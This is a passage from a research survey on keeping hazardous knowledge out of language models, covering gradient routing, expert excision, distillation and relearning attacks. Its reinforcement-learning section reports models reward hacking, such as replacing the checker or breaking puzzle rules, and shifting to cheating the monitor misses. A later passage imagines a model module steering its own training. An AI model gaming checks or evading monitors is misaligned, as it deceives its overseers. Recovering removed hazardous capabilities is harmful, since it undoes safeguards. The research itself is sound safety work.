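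Ghosal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million articles. To remove an article, they switched off its sinks and switched on those of the most similar article. The model lost most facts that appeared only in the removed article but kept those that other articles shared. It closely matched a model retrained without the article. Gradient ascent and a related post-hoc method damaged the shared facts about as quickly as the facts they were meant to remove.

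The researchers also trained a model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, treating the books as one source. When they turned off the Harry Potter sinks and fine-tuned the model on part of the books, it learned about as slowly as a model that had never trained on them. The post-hoc method lost its effect within 10 steps. Average scores on four general tests were 56.0% for NULLs and 55.5% for a standard model, so the separation did not visibly reduce general performance.

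This approach is attractive for copyright or privacy requests, but less so for a dangerous subject. Knowledge of viruses appears in many articles, so it would collect in the backbone by design unless the developer had treated the whole subject as one source before training. For this reason, GRAM limits how often restricted text can update the shared parameters. If the weights were published with an article's sinks only switched off, anyone who knew the title and the random-number generator could switch them back on. Permanent removal means setting the sinks' parameters to zero, and any other article would then lose an average of 1.25 of its 100 sinks per layer.

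*Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar separation to image generators. It splits the attention layers into safe, unsafe and shared branches and removes the unsafe branch after training. For an image of a rifle on sand, the unsafe branch receives the words "an assault rifle", while the shared branch receives a description of a dark object on sand. This lets the shared branch learn about lighting and composition from the image.

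In one test, the safe categories were 131 kinds of dog and related animals, and the unsafe categories were 869 others. When asked for unsafe categories, models trained on all the images drew recognisable examples 56% to 67% of the time, compared with 0% for the model with its unsafe branch removed. Training on the unsafe images also helped with the safe categories, where this model produced better images than one trained only on safe images.

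## Experiments with missing or wrong labels

With perfect labels, gradient routing can do no better than deleting the data. But classifiers miss some documents, and the whole network learns from every document a filter misses. Routing may reduce this problem, because the removable part has already learned much of what a missed document contains. When researchers withheld labels at random, routing removed more of the unwanted knowledge than filtering did, though general performance was usually somewhat worse.

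### How absorption works

In the earlier two-parameter model, the prediction is r + f, the target is 1, and each step moves a parameter by half the remaining error. A labelled example updates only f, which the developer later deletes, while an unlabelled example updates both parameters.

If labelled examples have already raised f to 0.9, the remaining error is 0.1, so an unlabelled example moves f and r by only 0.05 each. The prediction then reaches 1, and later examples don't change r. Without a removable part, the first unlabelled example would have moved r by 0.5, and a few more would have taken it close to 1. The way f protects r here is called absorption.

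It depends on f learning first. If the very first example has no label, r and f both move to 0.5, and deleting f leaves a prediction of 0.5. When the examples come in random order and a share u of them has no label, r ends up on average at

r = u / (1 + u)

For 100 documents that all state the same fact, the results are:

| Documents missed | Prediction after filtering | Average prediction after routing and deleting f |
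|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

A filter that misses ten of these documents is no more useful in practice than having no filter, while routing gets worse gradually. The formula also gives 0.23, the same amount that remained when GRAM let 30% of labelled text update the shared parameters. Missing 30% of the labels therefore does as much harm in the toy as that deliberate leak.

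Real documents differ, and f can't already predict a fact that appears only in an unlabelled document. Absorption could still help if the network relies on its removable part, f, for the whole subject. Let the prediction be r + s f, where s is the strength of the connection from f to the output. A small training step moves r in proportion to the error and f in proportion to s times the error, and the prediction multiplies f's movement by s again. So r picks up only 1/(1 + s²) of the new fact, or half if s is 1 and a tenth if s is 3.

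Cloud and colleagues proposed absorption as an explanation for their 2024 results. In their account, routing a limited set of examples creates features that are useful for a wider subject. The network then uses these features on related text that has no label. This lowers its errors on that text, so the other parameters never need to learn the same features.

This can only happen if the removable part is on when the network processes the unlabelled text. SGTM switches it off for text labelled as retained, so the rest of the network would learn as much from a dangerous document with that label as it would under filtering. A developer who uses SGTM therefore needs some text known to be harmless, and should leave doubtful documents unlabelled.

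### Forest stories without labels

The first test used the children's stories from the 2024 experiments. Cloud and colleagues withheld the labels from some of the forest stories and treated those stories as retained data. Whenever labels were missing, routing raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did, both before and after fine-tuning on 64 of them. In *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, Nardo (2025) puts the increases at about 0.5 for routing and 0.3 for filtering with half the stories labelled, and at about 0.25 for routing and 0.15 for filtering with a quarter labelled.

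DEMix, which runs only one subject's module at a time, did much worse. When labels were incomplete, the model predicted forest stories better after the researchers deleted its forest-story module. That module had trained only on labelled forest stories, while the other had trained on all the retained stories and the unlabelled forest stories. This fits the idea that absorption requires both parts to work on the same text.

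Routing also made the model worse at the stories it was supposed to keep, in proportion to how much data the researchers routed. Some of the extra loss on forest stories may therefore come from general damage to the model.

The repair step in this method is also a weak point, because it fine-tunes the model on retained text after the deletion. If that text includes missed documents, the model can relearn the unwanted material. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) describes this problem for models that have learned from corrupted data. REM works on a model that has already been trained. It moves the effects of the bad data into newly added parameters, then removes those parameters.

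### Spanish stories in an English model

Shilov and colleagues ran a more careful test of SGTM, in which they tried to keep Spanish out of a 64-million-parameter model. They had Claude 3 Haiku translate a collection of children's stories into Spanish, giving 466 million tokens of English and 718 million of Spanish. Since they knew the language of every story, they could decide exactly how many labels to withhold. They pooled the unlabelled Spanish stories with three quarters of the English ones, and the other quarter of the English stories had correct labels.

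The filtered model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when the filter missed even a little Spanish, while SGTM's dropped more slowly. With 1% of the Spanish stories unlabelled, SGTM removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter. But its final loss on English was about the same as the filtered model's after 80% of training. A developer would have to decide whether better removal was worth losing the benefit of roughly a fifth of the training run.

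Classifiers also flag harmless text, so the researchers varied both kinds of error. SGTM's advantage on Spanish was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish text, and disappeared when it caught all of it. SGTM's disadvantage on English shrank as the classifier got worse.

When the classifier flags harmless text by mistake, SGTM lets that text update only the removable parameters, so most of what the model learns from it is lost when those parameters are removed. SGTM would also largely waste the roughly 30 million harmless documents that O'Brien and colleagues deleted. Instead of using SGTM, a developer with a weak classifier could lower the filter's threshold to catch more. Rathi and Radford found that this works with enough extra pretraining compute. Both methods use compute to make up for bad labels, so the choice between them is partly about how to use that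 compute.

### Measuring what leaks

To find out how much the retained parameters had learned from unlabelled Spanish, Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with ordinary models trained on all the English stories and varying amounts of Spanish. They looked for the amount of Spanish that gave an ordinary model the same loss on Spanish as the SGTM model after deletion. They call the following ratio leakage:

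leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens)

When 20% of the Spanish stories had no label, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. Its loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000, so the leakage was

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

A filter has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model trains normally on any text the filter misses. A filter would have to catch 99.87% of the 718 million Spanish tokens to leave only 965,000. SGTM achieved the same loss on Spanish with a classifier that caught 80%.

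This doesn't mean that SGTM removed 99.3% of what a model could learn from the unlabelled stories. A model learns the most common words and patterns early, so it learns far more from the first million tokens than from the last million. The researchers also measured leakage without logit calibration, which may make it look smaller than it is.

Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish stories unlabelled. Regardless of size, every model had 64 removable units per layer to absorb the Spanish, which is 12.5% of the MLP units in the smallest model and about 3% in the largest.

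The larger models also trained on more text, roughly in proportion to their size, so their removable parts had more labelled Spanish to learn from. The extra text might explain the trend as well as model size does. Shilov and colleagues contrast their result with research on data poisoning, where a roughly constant number of malicious documents could influence models of different sizes. If the same holds for dangerous knowledge, filters would need to become more accurate as models and their training sets grow, while SGTM would tolerate the same share of errors. The largest model in this comparison had 64 million parameters, so the trend is weak evidence about models thousands of times as large.

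### Where the gradients go

Low leakage is what absorption predicts, but it doesn't show how the model avoided learning Spanish. Shilov and colleagues therefore looked at the gradients. They took a model that SGTM had trained with perfect labels, gave it new stories without any masking, and measured the relative gradient norm

‖∇θ‖ / ‖θ‖

for the removable and the retained parameters. It is the size of the gradient for a group of parameters, divided by the size of the parameters themselves. Without a mask, nothing prevented a Spanish story from updating the whole network equally.

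Spanish stories produced gradients mostly in the removable parameters, and English stories mostly in the retained ones. The removable parameters received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English, while the retained parameters received only slightly larger gradients from English than from Spanish.

That last result is a little awkward, because it suggests that Spanish stories still changed the retained parameters almost as much as English ones did. Shilov and colleagues think the direction of the changes may matter more than their size, and leave this to future work. The measurement also comes from a finished model, so it can't show what happened early in training, which is when most of the leakage happens in the toy, before f has learned much.

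### Half the labels missing in GRAM

Roland and colleagues withheld labels from half their training data. On unlabelled text, GRAM runs and updates the core and all its modules. Filtering and LoRA adapters have to treat that text as general, so the shared network learns the restricted subjects from it. LoRA's adapters can't absorb this knowledge because they are added only after the base model has finished training.

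GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. The filtered model predicted those subjects as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, even though half the restricted text had been correctly labelled and removed. GRAM's general performance remained competitive. The three methods had been nearly equal with complete labels, so the missing labels changed the ranking.

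These ratios were measured before any fine-tuning attack, so they don't show how much an attacker could recover. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption, but say they have not yet investigated this explanation directly.

### Classifiers that miss whole kinds of text

The missing labels in the story experiments were mostly random, which is the easiest case for routing. An unlabelled Spanish story uses the same words and grammar as thousands of labelled ones, so training on those prepares the removable part for it. Real classifiers make systematic errors. A word list of technical terms, for example, would miss forum posts written in plain language. A module trained on scientific papers might not recognise such posts either, and then the rest of the network would learn from them.

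Some evidence suggests that absorption can extend beyond the labelled examples. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, "California", to one entry in the hidden states of a 303-million-parameter model. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. In their virology experiment, leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the test barely changed the increase in loss on virology text, which was 0.17 instead of 0.18, so the removable units had also absorbed information about the surrounding words.

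Wikipedia is a more natural test because its topic classifier makes its own mistakes, and articles outside biology contain some biology. SGTM trained on the medical and chemistry articles that the strict filter deleted, so Shilov and colleagues see its lead over that filter as evidence that it tolerates such errors. But that lead mostly disappeared under the relearning attack. The same classifier also selected the biology articles in the test, so the test couldn't measure how much the model knew about biology that the classifier tends to miss.

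A direct test would label articles about bacteria but not those about viruses, and then check how much virology remained after deletion.

### Routing behaviour that a monitor only sometimes detects

The best evidence about systematic errors comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program gives each attempt a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A model can learn to earn the reward without doing the task properly, which is called reward hacking. Developers can use a monitor to flag such attempts, but it will miss some.

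*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called GRAFT using monitors with deliberate blind spots. GRAFT freezes a finished model and adds two small sets of units to every layer, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. Attempts flagged by the monitor update only the forget adapter, and other attempts update both. The developer deletes the forget adapter at the end. GRAFT includes some training with that adapter switched off so that the model still works without it.

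In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It returned a solution and the program that checks it, and earned the reward if its own version of the checker accepted the solution. The model could cheat by replacing the checker with one that accepts anything, removing the rule that each number must appear exactly once, or swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor flagged every response that replaced the checker and no others, so it missed the other two kinds of cheating.

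Without any intervention, the model replaced the checker in most attempts. Penalising flagged attempts stopped this, but the model then removed the rule about the numbers in about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. With GRAFT, the complete model replaced the checker in up to 38% of attempts. After the deletion, the model cheated in 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before training. Its solve rate was also 16 to 19 percentage points higher than the starting model's, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

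Ward and colleagues compared routing with dropping flagged attempts in six simpler tasks, using a 135-million-parameter model. In one, the model answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earned extra reward for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor caught every word except "indeed". Penalising flagged answers led the model to answer that a banana is "indeed" yellow. Across the six tasks, dropping flagged attempts had much the same effect as penalising them, and the models kept cheating, almost entirely in ways the monitor couldn't detect. Models trained with GRAFT cheated least, although they often did worse at the task itself than the penalised models.

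The ranking held when the monitor also missed detectable cheating at random. Even when the monitor caught only a tenth of such cases, the GRAFT model cheated less than a model trained with penalties, and often far less than one trained with no intervention.

Dropping or penalising detected cheating leaves undetected cheating as the only kind that earns reward. GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged, so detectable cheating earns just as much, and training doesn't tend to replace it with something subtler. In the puzzle experiment, the undetectable tricks never became common, so the retain adapter had little opportunity to learn them. This advantage doesn't carry over to pretraining, because the training text stays the same whatever the model learns to do.

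Ward and colleagues therefore also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of recorded coding sessions, half of which involved cheating. Only a fifth of the cheating sessions were labeled. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the GRAFT model cheated in none of 99 test tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered sessions and about 80% for GRAFT without routing. Without that prompt, models trained with most methods rarely cheated, and the differences were unclear. The team did only one training run per method, and labels were again missing at random.

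Either of the toy's two forms of absorption could explain these results. The forget adapter might leave less error for the retain adapter to learn from, or it might take a larger share of each update. Ward and colleagues use "absorption" only for the second and call their evidence for it weak. In informal experiments on simple tasks, the gradients separated less strongly between the adapters than Shilov and colleagues had found.

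Routing failed when the detected behaviour poorly represented the rest. In a task about adding numbers, the researchers reversed which words the monitor could catch, and the GRAFT model then cheated about 60% of the time. A similar reversal did little harm in two other tasks, where the monitor still caught a substantial share of the cheating. When cheating was possible in only half the number puzzles, GRAFT tied with inoculation prompting, a method that adds an instruction to cheat during training and then removes it.

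### The argument over whether routing beats filtering

Nardo argued for routing on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, before the SGTM and GRAM papers. Nardo's argument is that a capable enough model will learn dangerous facts from mislabelled text whenever they help it predict that text, but that routing makes it easier for the model to use the copy in the removable part than to store another one elsewhere. Nardo adds that this works only if the removable part is large enough to hold the knowledge.

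According to the post, routing also allows a kind of monitoring that filtering does not. For example, a developer could switch off a model's knowledge of how it is tested and see whether its test results change, which might expose a model that deliberately underperforms.

Jack Sanderson replied that leading AI companies would probably choose the method that performed better, and routing performed worse. In the 2024 experiments, better forgetting with routing came with worse results on retained text, which was not true of filtering. Sanderson also knew of no relearning attacks on routed models comparable to those on filtered ones. He thought routing was mainly attractive because developers could use it when good labels were unavailable.

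Later work has weakened both objections. SGTM had a compute penalty of about 5% on general subjects in the Wikipedia experiment, and an 800-million-parameter GRAM model predicted general text nearly as well as an ordinary model. Both methods resisted relearning about as well as filtering. The penalty varies a lot, though, and was roughly 20% in the Spanish experiment. Roland and colleagues also expect that building GRAM into a commercial training system would take significant effort.

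Another commenter, "the gears to ascension", expected the knowledge to leak into earlier layers. When the removable part is active, gradients pass back through it and can train the layers before it to produce the inputs it uses. The commenter gave a 63% chance that the network would still learn significantly more of the bad behaviour than one trained on filtered data, but later acknowledged misreading which experiments already existed.

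SGTM blocks this route for labelled text, which can't update any retained parameters, but not for unlabelled text. For example, the earlier layers might learn to recognise viruses while only the removable units learned how to use that information. Deleting those units would produce a high loss and low measured leakage, but an attacker would have less to rebuild. A relearning attack is the better test for this. In the Wikipedia experiment, SGTM's biology loss fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's, which would fit a leak into the earlier layers but could have other causes.

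*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* suggests putting a standard marker in dangerous documents. A third reply to the post imagines a model that tries to use this marker to influence its own training. If the removable part could tell from the marker when it was about to be updated, it could cause errors on all other text, and the rest of the network would learn to correct those errors in ways that suited the removable part.

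That scheme can only work if the removable part is active but not updated on some text while the rest of the network learns from it. This never happens in SGTM, GRAM or GRAFT, because the removable part is either updated or switched off whenever the other parameters learn from a text. The scheme would also require a degree of planning that nobody has shown in a removable module.

A simpler version of the problem can arise without planning. If every labelled document contains a visible marker, the network could learn to use the removable part only when the marker is present, and unmarked documents would train the other parameters as usual. Cloud and colleagues tested something similar with a small network that had to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a five-by-five grid. The network's input showed which squares had reliable labels, and ordinary training taught it to avoid the ghost only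 when the ghost had a reliable label. Routing separated the two behaviours even when only 1% of squares had labels, but the task was far simpler than learning from text. A developer could avoid the risk by storing the labels separately and removing the markers before training.

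## Experiments on models that already have the knowledge

Filtering and gradient routing have to start before a model learns the unwanted subject. If a developer discovers a dangerous capability in a finished model, deleting the data means training a new model. With less compute, the developer can reverse the gradients after pretraining or move the knowledge into removable parameters. The developer can also suppress the capability and then train another model on the suppressed model's outputs.

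### Gradient ascent on a finished model

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried plain gradient ascent on three open-weight models, Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4, as a comparison for their own method. Ascent on text related to biological weapons lowered the models' scores on the WMDP biology questions from about 80% to 25%, the level of guessing. It also ruined their general performance, lowering their MMLU scores to between 23% and 28% and their scores on a test of mathematical word problems to zero.

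Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions reversed much of this damage in Qwen3.5, raising its MMLU score from 28.1% to 80.5%, close to the original 82.4%. The model had therefore kept most of its general knowledge even while it was answering almost at random. Intern-S2 recovered only to 46.9%, and Gemma 4 to 27.3%.

A relearning attack on a model in this state is hard to interpret. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), gradient ascent wrecked a 7-billion-parameter model. A relearning attack then raised the model's accuracy on the forget set by 17 percentage points, but its general accuracy rose by 28 points. The fine-tuning was partly repairing the whole model, so the recovery on the forget set is weak evidence of how well gradient ascent had removed that knowledge.

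Training on retained text at the same time limits the damage, but the forgetting may not last. On Gemma 4, this combination cut the WMDP biology score from 78.9% to 28.6%, while MMLU fell by less than four points. Fine-tuning on instructions, even with the life-science material removed, then brought the biology score back to 77.4%.

The strength of the ascent is also hard to set. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used the same combination to make a small model forget multiplication and division. The model still got 83% of those problems right at a learning rate of 0.000007, but only 1.5% at 0.000008.

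Changes that are too small can disappear when the developer saves the model. Training software often stores each parameter as a 32-bit number, while published weights usually have 16 bits. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, calculate that rounding to 16 bits erases any change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a parameter's value. They used gradient ascent and a related method to make an 8-billion-parameter model worse at Perl programming. The drop in the probability of correct Perl code was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies than during training, though other differences in the arithmetic may explain some of that gap.

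Together with Glarou and Jaggi's finding that gradient ascent after pretraining added almost no protection, these results suggest that reversing gradients works much better during pretraining than afterwards.

### How REX adapts routing to a finished model

A gradient mask controls where new learning goes, but it doesn't move what a model already knows. Jin and colleagues try to get around this with REX, short for "relocating into removable experts". It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that scores them for every token. The layer runs only the K experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs:

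y = Σ_{i ∈ top K} gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the token's hidden state, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the router's weight for that output. Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 route each token to eight of 256 experts in each layer, and Gemma 4 routes each token to eight of 128.

REX then has five steps:

1. **Copy:** In each layer, find the eight experts that the router chooses much more often for forget text than for general text. Add a copy of each, and multiply the originals' parameters by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7 to weaken them.
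2. **Mask:** Train on both kinds of text, letting forget text update only the copies and general text only the original experts, much as in SGTM. Switch the copies off on general text, and freeze attention and the other shared parameters.
3. **Steer:** Add penalties that push the router to send forget text to the copies and general text elsewhere.
4. **Excise:** Delete the copies.
5. **Clean up:** Apply RMU to the remaining experts in a few early layers, to scramble what they still hold.

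Subtracting the frequency on general text matters in the first step because the experts used most on forget text are often used on all text. For biology, the second and third steps took 209 to 273 million tokens, far fewer than pretraining. The copies' share of the routing weight on biology text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%.

"Relocating" is a slightly misleading name. In four of the six experiments, including both on Qwen3.5, the copies had a learning rate of zero, so they stayed near-duplicates of existing experts and forget text changed only the router. In those runs, any knowledge in the copies was there from the start, and REX worked by weakening the originals and retraining them on general text.

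### Results on three open-weight models

Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine unlearning methods, including RMU. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions. These are the scores on the WMDP biology questions:

| Method | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| REX | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
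| REX after fine-tuning | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 37.4% | 29.2% |
| RMU after fine-tuning | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |

All the older methods that had left the model usable ended at 60.8% or higher. REX also had the lowest final scores on cybersecurity, between 27% and 34%, though on Gemma 4 its score was only 1.5 points lower than the next best method's. REX's weakest result was on biology with Intern-S2, where fine-tuning brought back almost half of what REX had removed.

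The gain came with losses in neighbouring subjects. REX lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score by 5.2 points before fine-tuning, while RMU left it unchanged. More than half of the loss came from ten biology and health subjects. The score on those subjects fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, which would make the model a noticeably worse assistant for a medical student.

Deleting experts does not in itself cause the forgetting. When the researchers deleted eight random original experts from each layer of Intern-S2 instead of the copies, the biology score averaged 78.9%. Deleting the copies lowered it to 64.3%. The two deletions had almost the same effect on MMLU.

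Jin and colleagues go further and conclude that the copies store the hazardous knowledge, because putting them back into the finished Qwen3.5 model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. But before the RMU cleanup, the model had scored 62.9% without the copies, so the remaining parameters still held a lot of the knowledge. Much of the 48-point jump more likely occurred because the copies give the model a route around the scrambled experts.

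### How much of the removal was RMU

The paper's controls make it possible to separate the two effects. They include a version of the excised model fine-tuned without the copies, and a model given the same RMU cleanup without excision.

| Treatment (WMDP biology score) | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excision only | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Excision and RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
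| Excision and RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| RMU only, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning returned the excised model almost exactly to its score before the cleanup. The fine-tuning seems to have undone RMU but left the effect of the excision in place. On Gemma 4, some of the cleanup apparently survived.

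The excision did have a lasting effect, since the models that had gone through RMU alone ended about 16 points higher. After the same fine-tuning, the excised models' above-chance scores were about a third lower than the original models' on Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, and 43% lower on Gemma 4. None of the usable older methods achieved as large a reduction on Qwen3.5 or Intern-S2, but the reductions on all three models are much smaller than one would expect from the headline result.

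The headline scores are lower because Jin and colleagues put the copies back before fine-tuning and removed them again afterwards. This resembles absorption. With its copies in place, Qwen3.5 answered 80.8% of the biology questions correctly before fine-tuning, so repairing the scrambled experts would have done little to improve its answers. Intern-S2 with its copies scored 61.9% and improved to 78.6% during fine-tuning. Its score without the copies rose by 25 points, so some of the improvement must have come from changes to the parameters that stayed.

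### The developer's fine-tuning and the attacker's

REX was therefore fine-tuned under better conditions than the methods it was compared with, which had no copies to protect them. A developer would have the same advantage in its own post-training, because it can keep the copies until the model is ready for release. The result shows that general fine-tuning does not always restore all of the removed knowledge.

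REX may not be the best way to prepare a model for release, because a developer could instead finish post-training and then apply RMU. Jin and colleagues did not test that order, but on Intern-S2, RMU reached 37.4% before any fine-tuning, well below REX's final 55.0%. Their instructions also left out life science, which a commercial assistant would normally need.

An attacker who downloads the public model has no copies to put back, so the relevant scores are the 63.0%, 64.6% and 55.7% in the second table. These scores come from fine-tuning on instructions without biology. The experiments include no attack with hazardous text and no comparison with a model that had never learned the subject, so they don't show how much biology text an attacker would need to recover the rest of the knowledge.

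The attacker might also have a shortcut. *GRIP* (2026) describes how unlearning in mixture-of-experts models can steer the router away from the experts that hold the knowledge without erasing that knowledge. An attacker can then recover it by forcing the model to use those experts. Excision prevents this for the deleted copies, but the originals are still in the public model, weakened and retrained on general text. An attacker could try to strengthen them or send more tokens to them.

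### A perfect imitation that still remembers

Another approach is to train a new model on the outputs of the old one. Lee and colleagues tested it on models small enough that they could also train a version, which they call the oracle, without the forget set. In one setting, they used a 100-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and the forget set was Korean. In the other, they used a 300-million-parameter model trained on English text and arithmetic, and the goal was to remove multiplication and division.

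They first asked whether unlearning would last if it made a model's outputs match the oracle's. To find out, they used distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Training minimises

KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σᵥ p_T(v) log( p_T(v) / p_S(v) )

where v runs over the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the probabilities from the teacher and the student. The value is zero when the two agree completely. One student started from the parameters of the full model, which knew Korean, and another started from random parameters. Both learned to match the oracle almost exactly, on forget text as well as retained text.

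The researchers then fine-tuned both students and the oracle on the forget set for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens of Korean. They tried ten learning rates and took the attacker's best result at each point. The student that started from the full model relearned quickly, while the one that started from random parameters relearned about as slowly as the oracle.

Lee and colleagues gave unlearning an advantage that no real developer has, since anyone with an oracle could release the oracle itself. Even so, changing a model's outputs did not remove the knowledge. The two students behaved almost identically before the attack, so the difference after it must come from what the first student kept of its original parameters.

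### Teaching a new model from a suppressed one

In practice, the teacher has to be a model that has gone through ordinary unlearning. Lee and colleagues used MaxEnt, RMU, and gradient ascent combined with training on retained text. They then trained a randomly initialized student on the teacher's predictions for the original pretraining text, including the Korean text.

Leaving the Korean text in does little harm because the teacher no longer predicts it well. MaxEnt raised the teacher's loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, about the loss from assigning every token in the vocabulary equal probability. A student trained to copy those predictions also learns to spread probability evenly, so it doesn't learn from the teacher which Korean words should come next.

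These students relearned the forget set much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where a poor teacher limited what distillation could achieve. That teacher still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the MaxEnt teacher.

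The method mainly saves labelling work. The developer needs labelled examples only for the first unlearning step, which used less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires classifying every document. But the student will also learn whatever the unlearning failed to suppress in the teacher, and the experiment can't reveal such failures because Korean is too distinct from English.

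### Resetting only part of the model

A student with random parameters needs about as much training as the original model did. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, short for "unlearn, noise, distill on outputs", which damages the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation. The student starts from

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + α β N

where N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model the noise replaces. If α is 0, nothing changes. If α and β are both 1, the student starts from scratch. The undamaged suppressed model is the teacher, and distillation normally continues until the student has regained 95% of its performance on retained data.

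Raising α made it harder to teach the students the forget set, but repairing them took more training. Changing β had less effect. At α = 0.6, the repair took roughly 35% of the pretraining text for the language model and 20% for the arithmetic model. At the strongest settings, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much compute.

That saving is probably overstated, because the researchers measured compute in training steps, which leaves out the teacher's forward pass in each distillation step. That pass takes about a third as much compute as an ordinary training step on a model of the same size. Including it would raise the range to roughly 80% to 107%, so at the strongest settings the advantage over filtering and retraining is mainly in the labels.

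The method gave a weaker result on a model pretrained by someone else. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Google's Gemma-2-2B with α = 0.25 and no noise, which shrinks every parameter by a quarter. In attacks with several kinds of data, it made both RMU and MaxEnt more resistant to relearning on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions. But MMLU fell by about 5 percentage points, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability.

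Stronger resets did too much damage to repair with the available compute. After distillation, the MMLU score was 55% for the original model, 49% at α = 0.25, 37% at α = 0.35 and 25%, the score expected from guessing, at α = 0.6. The researchers attribute this to the short repair, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of Gemma's pretraining text. If Gemma needed the same share of its pretraining text as the small models did at α = 0.6, the repair would take 400 to 700 billion tokens. A large developer could afford that, but nobody has shown that the repair would work at this scale.

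### Can the teacher pass on what it hides?

Training a student model on a teacher's outputs can transfer more than those outputs visibly contain. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and trained a student on the answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 44%, and to 60% when they trained only the attention layers. A student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 27%.

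In these experiments, the student and the teacher came from the same base model. Earlier work found that a preference for owls passed between models that shared a base but not between models with different bases. This is a reason to prefer a student with random parameters to UNDO's student, which keeps part of the teacher. Dubiński and colleagues also got stronger transfer in several experiments when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, as UNDO's student does, instead of the teacher's chosen words.

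The danger may be small for an unlearned teacher, because it has been trained not to show the capability, whereas the letter-counting teacher used its skill whenever someone asked. Lee and colleagues also ran relearning attacks, which would have exposed some transferred knowledge, and found little sign of it at high values of α. Nobody has directly tested whether facts pass from an unlearned teacher to a partly reset student.

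### Does lasting removal have to be expensive?

Bruce Lee, the first author of the distillation paper, argues in *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* that robust unlearning may be impossible with little compute. Lee reasons that the same parameters serve many purposes, so removing a capability means rebuilding much of the network. Heavy damage to the parameters is therefore necessary, in Lee's view, but doesn't guarantee success. Lee recommends unlearning before distillation because companies already distil large models into smaller ones to save money, so adding unlearning would cost little extra.

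Proud and Fram's experiments with Perl fit this view. When they applied RMU to all 36 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of Perl problems it solved fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps, which left almost no time to stop before other abilities suffered. Editing only one layer kept the damage to Python, Bash and general text within their limits in all five runs, but eight training examples were then enough to restore at least half of the lost Perl performance in every run.

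The best counter-evidence is RepSelect, whose effect largely survived fine-tuning even though one run takes only 5 to 20 minutes. Sondej and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how the method worked and targeted the same weaker patterns it changes. This raised the average probability of the right answer on biology questions only from 0.017 to 0.023, less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

Those attackers had 282 short texts, while those in the Korean experiment had about 8 million tokens. RepSelect may be robust only against small attacks, or Lee may be too pessimistic about methods that use little compute. Running the larger attack on both a model treated with RepSelect and one that had never learned the subject would help settle the question.

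## Evidence from released models and from knowledge supplied after training

The experiments so far tested what a model's parameters contain. But someone using a released model can put the missing text in the prompt, give the model a search tool, or have it infer the missing facts from the knowledge it retains. Some released models are also hundreds of times as large as the experimental ones, and their developers publish much less about the training.

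### Putting the missing text in the prompt

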